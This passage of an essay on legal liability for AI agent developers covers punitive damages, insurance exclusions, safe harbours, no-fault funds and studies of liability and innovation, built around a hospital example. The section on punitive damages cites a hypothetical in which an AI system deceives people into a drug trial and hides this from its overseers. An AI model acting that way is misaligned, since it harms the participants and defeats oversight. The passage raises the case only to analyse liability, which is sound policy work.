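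A developer can still choose an easy test, such as one without internet access for an agent that customers will use online. Outside testers could make this harder to do. Strict liability gives the developer less reason to choose an easy test, because the victim does not have to prove what the developer knew. Even the development-risk defence in European product liability law depends on the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so a developer gains nothing under it by avoiding its own tests.

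### Threatening people instead of companies

A company that leaves out the safeguard saves 500,000 euros. The engineer or manager who might be prosecuted usually gets little of that money, so has little reason to take a personal risk for it. The threat of prison can therefore work when the expected damages are too low to deter the company, or when the company could not pay them.

The incentive that criminal liability gives developers to spend on safety depends on the chance of conviction, which is low in the hospital case because of the one-in-three doubt about the safeguard. A longer maximum sentence would add little incentive if prosecutors cannot prove the charge.

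People may also respond to the threat of prosecution by protecting themselves. An engineer could demand every available safeguard, including some that cost more than the harm they prevent, because the company pays for them. Another could stop putting doubts in writing. An offence of concealing test results has fewer of these side effects, since people can avoid committing it by being honest. Corporate fines make the company pay and do not depend on victims suing, but in Germany they usually require proof of an individual's wrongdoing.

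### Harm that no company can pay for

A company cannot lose more than it owns. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it owns too little to pay for the harm it causes. Suppose a developer is worth 10 million euros and its agent has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing 1 billion euros of harm. The expected harm is 1 million euros a year, but the developer's expected loss is only 10,000, so it would refuse to spend 20,000 euros a year on a precaution that removed the danger.

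Trout asked whether AI companies could pay 20 billion dollars, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. On figures from mid-2025, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could. Many start-ups probably could not, and Anthropic and OpenAI would have depended on investors giving them more money. Figures for those two companies go out of date quickly because their revenues were growing fast. Limited assets are therefore likely to be a problem mainly for smaller developers and for catastrophes that cause well over 20 billion dollars in damage.

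#### Punitive damages

If a catastrophe would bankrupt a developer, courts can influence that developer only before it happens. Weil therefore proposes punitive damages for near-catastrophes. In Weil's example, an AI system deceives people into joining a drug trial and hides this from its overseers. A hundred participants each suffer 100,000 dollars of harm, so ordinary damages total 10 million dollars. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing 1 trillion dollars. The expected cost of that risk is 2 billion dollars. Divided among the participants, this would give each of them 20 million dollars on top of ordinary damages.

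The size of the extra award depends on an estimate of the chance of harm. If the true chance was 0.02 per cent instead of 0.2, the award should be one-tenth as large. Weil replies that every policy for reducing AI risk relies on such an estimate, and that a jury at least knows how the system failed. The calculation also needs to allow for dangerous deployments that never lead to a lawsuit. If only one in ten led to a lawsuit, a developer would expect to pay 200 million dollars for creating a 2-billion-dollar risk.

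American law would have to change first, because punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and courts are reluctant to award a high multiple of the ordinary damages. In this example, the multiple would be 200. Weil acknowledges that the method fails if catastrophes come without smaller incidents first, or if the cheapest way to prevent small harms does nothing to prevent large ones.

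Punitive damages have a simpler use for ordinary harms, which is to make up for the cases where the developer pays nothing. If only 40 per cent of harms lead to payment, awarding two and a half times the loss in those cases makes the developer's expected payments equal to the total harm. Under strict liability, the developer in the hospital case would then buy the safeguard. Germany has no punitive damages, so it would instead have to raise the share of victims who are paid.

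### Insurance and the new exclusions

Weil suggests requiring AI developers to carry more insurance as their models become more dangerous. A developer that could neither get insurance nor raise enough capital of its own would have to keep its system off the market. Developers that did release a system would start paying for the risk on the day of release instead of after an accident.

Insurance can also make companies less careful, which economists call moral hazard. If the developer in the hospital case pays the same premium with or without the safeguard, it has no financial reason to add one. If 70 per cent of harms lead to payment and the premium matches the insurer's expected costs, adding the safeguard cuts the premium from 1.05 million euros to 350,000. The developer then has the same reason to invest as if it were uninsured. To set such a premium, the insurer has to know whether the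 safeguard is switched on and how well it works.

Insurance improves on ordinary liability only where something else, such as limited assets or overconfidence, makes companies careless. Trout therefore finds insurance most promising for catastrophes and much less so for small product accidents. Trout recommends a narrow insurance requirement for the few leading developers, with a specialised insurer that they might own jointly. Trout works for a company that insures AI and so has an interest in recommending insurance, but insurers would earn more from a general duty to insure.

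Insurers may not yet know enough to fill this role. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of the underwriters at Lloyd's of London thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. But in another survey, only one business in five reported a mature way of governing autonomous agents. Insurers normally use loss records to set prices, but these records go out of date quickly when agents change every few months. Trout and colleagues propose that insurers test agents regularly, much as insurers already use simulated attacks to assess computer security.

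Many American insurers are instead reducing their exposure to AI risk. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three standard exclusions for generative AI that insurers increasingly want to use. One removes bodily injury and property damage from the part of a business policy that covers products. The forms define generative AI broadly enough to include an agent built on a language model. An American developer whose policy contained this exclusion would probably have to pay for the hospital patient's injury with its own money. By the time Trout and colleagues wrote, regulators had approved more than 80 per cent of the AI exclusion forms insurers had filed.

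Some insurers offer cover for AI. Trout and colleagues report limits of up to 50 million dollars, which would easily cover the harms in the hospital case but not a catastrophe. Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some British insurers are moving towards explicit cover, while American insurers still focus on exclusions.

Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They found that the market is dividing AI risks into those that insurers expressly cover, those they exclude, and those that older policies may or may not cover. The comparison uses only what insurers say publicly, so it doesn't show what they would pay. The most serious new obstacle they identify is that many businesses depend on the same few models. One faulty model could produce claims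 from thousands of policyholders at once, and insurance works badly when everyone has losses at the same time.

The effect of an insurance exclusion on safety depends on the developer's finances. A rich developer without insurance bears the whole loss, so it has a strong reason to prevent it. A small developer may go bankrupt after one serious injury and leave the patient unpaid, and there is no longer an insurer that might have insisted on safeguards.

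### What happened when liability rose

Economists have studied whether liability makes companies more or less innovative, mostly with data from American manufacturers. Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, found that higher liability costs went together with more innovation at low to moderate levels, but with less at very high levels. For the average firm in their sample, liability costs raised research spending relative to the firm's size by 15 per cent.

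This is evidence against the claim that liability always stifles innovation, but it is old and indirect. The study used data on large firms from the 1980s and measured research rather than accidents. It compared the firms at one point in time, so part of the link may exist because innovative firms attract more lawsuits.

#### When a supplier pays for someone else's product

The clearest evidence of harm to innovation comes from medical implants. In 1990 Vitek, the leading maker of a type of jaw implant, went bankrupt after its product caused widespread problems. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied a polymer for the implants and had far more money. Silicone suppliers faced similar lawsuits over breast implants, and large suppliers began to leave the implant market.

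*When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) compared American patents for implants with patents for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995. It excluded jaw and breast implants to test whether the effect had spread to other implants. After 1990, implant patenting fell by 36 per cent relative to other devices. It fell more among American firms than among foreign ones, which could still buy materials elsewhere, so a general loss of interest in implants probably does not explain the decline. The suppliers' own patenting of polymers did not fall. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers that had no part in designing or making the implants, and implant patenting gradually recovered four to five years later.

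Galasso and Luo estimate that the lost devices cost at least 4.1 billion dollars a year, without subtracting the value of any injuries that patients avoided. They say the same thing could happen in AI. A company that supplies a language model to thousands of businesses might stop serving medical start-ups if serving them exposed it to lawsuits, and would lose little revenue by doing so.

The comparison fits the developer in the hospital case less well, because DuPont sold a raw material, while this developer shaped the behaviour that injured the patient and can change it. The developer also cannot avoid the risk by refusing medical customers, since its agent reached the hospital while working for a software firm. The study is therefore a much stronger argument for sparing suppliers from liability when they have no control over a danger than when they do.

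#### When the manufacturer pays for its own product

A later study, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024), followed 45 leading medical device makers from 1995 to 2020. While a company was defending a major lawsuit, which took about seven years on average, it was about 40 per cent less likely to seek approval for a new product in the category at issue. Other companies in that category also slowed down, but less. The effect did not spread to other categories and disappeared soon after the litigation ended. Devices introduced during and after the lawsuits were safer than earlier ones.

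The finding about safety is encouraging for supporters of AI liability. The timing would be different for AI, where seven years is a very long time and a developer can repair an agent with an update. A lawsuit might therefore lead to faster repairs, unless the developer fears that a repair will look like an admission. Galasso and Luo note that, because of this risk, lawyers advise companies to think carefully before redesigning a product during litigation. Courts could help by not treating a prompt repair as evidence against the developer.

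Galasso and Luo also found that the availability of public reports of device problems substantially affected the likelihood of lawsuits. For some devices, the US regulator had kept such reports in an unpublished database. Public incident reports could have a similar effect for AI agents. If they raised the share of harms that lead to payment from 40 to 70 per cent, strict liability would be enough to make the developer in the hospital case buy the safeguard.

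#### A model of the AI supply chain

Research on AI companies is still mostly theoretical. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses. Those businesses pay for accidents such as bad advice to customers, while the supplier earns fees. In the model, competition generally leads the businesses to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The supplier may spend too little, because it receives only part of the benefit of a safer model.

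Legal minimum standards raise safety spending in this model, but strict ones reduce profits and might slow adoption or drive the supplier out of the market. Tsoy also finds that making the supplier liable for accidents works similarly. This is plausible because the companies negotiate a fee and can use it to shift costs to each other. The model leaves out catastrophes, and its companies respond to harm only if it costs them money. The hospital patient is not a customer of either company, so without liability the delayed operation might cost them nothing.

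### Safe harbours

A safe harbour is the kind of immunity ARI describes, which a company earns by meeting conditions set in advance, such as outside audits. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) describes tort liability as the default way the United States governs advanced AI, though courts or legislatures have yet to settle the details. Supporters of safe harbours want to replace some of that uncertainty with definite requirements.

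The hospital figures support part of this case. Under strict liability with 40 per cent of harms paid, the developer does not buy the safeguard. If a legislature offered full immunity to developers that installed it, the developer would buy it, because the safeguard costs 500,000 euros and the developer would avoid an expected 600,000 in damages. This safe harbour would in effect turn strict liability into negligence with a clear standard. A patient injured despite the safeguard would get nothing from the developer, and the developer would lose its reason to look for a better one.

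If meeting a standard protects developers from liability, their reason to spend on safety depends on what that standard requires. Trout and colleagues warn that legislators might write a premature or unhelpful standard into law, and that companies could satisfy it on paper without making their products safer. Some proposals would let the government license private organisations to test AI products, and withdraw the licence from those that do it badly. A developer whose product passed would be presumed to have taken proper care, but a victim could still try to prove otherwise. This is better than full immunity, because a developer that passed the test but ignored internal warnings could still be held liable.

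Medical devices offer a partial precedent. In 2008 the US Supreme Court ruled that federal approval shields manufacturers from many state-law claims over devices that have passed the regulator's strictest review. Galasso and Luo found that lawsuits over such devices fell afterwards. But the regulator reviews each of those devices before approving it, and no public authority reviews AI agents that way before release. For now, the safest bargain would protect developers from punitive damages, or from having voluntarily reported test results used as proof of intent, without limiting victims' ordinary claims.

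### No-fault funds

A no-fault fund would pay the patient without a dispute over fault, and it could also compensate people whose losses are too small to justify a lawsuit. The usual objection is that developers who pay a fixed contribution gain nothing from being careful. If every developer paid the same amount per task, the developer in the hospital case would save nothing by adding the safeguard.

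Contributions based on measured risk would solve this. If the fund charged the developer 1.5 million euros a year without the safeguard and 500,000 with it, the safeguard would save twice what it costs, whether or not any victim sued. The fund would need reliable test results to set these amounts, but developers would have a reason to make their agents look safer than they are. The fund would therefore need the power to inspect logs and punish false reports.

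For very large accidents, Trout and colleagues point to the way American nuclear power is insured. Ordinary insurers cover about the first 500 million dollars, the industry together covers about 13 billion more, and the government stands behind the rest. Each company would have to help pay for another's accident, so the companies have a reason to watch each other. Weil objects that this arrangement suits a technology that regulators know how to make safe, but nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI systems safe. Capping the developers' share would also weaken their reason to prevent the worst accidents.

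That objection is strong for catastrophes but does not apply to the hospital patient, whose loss is far below any such cap. A fund could pay the patient promptly and recover the money from a developer that left out a required safeguard.
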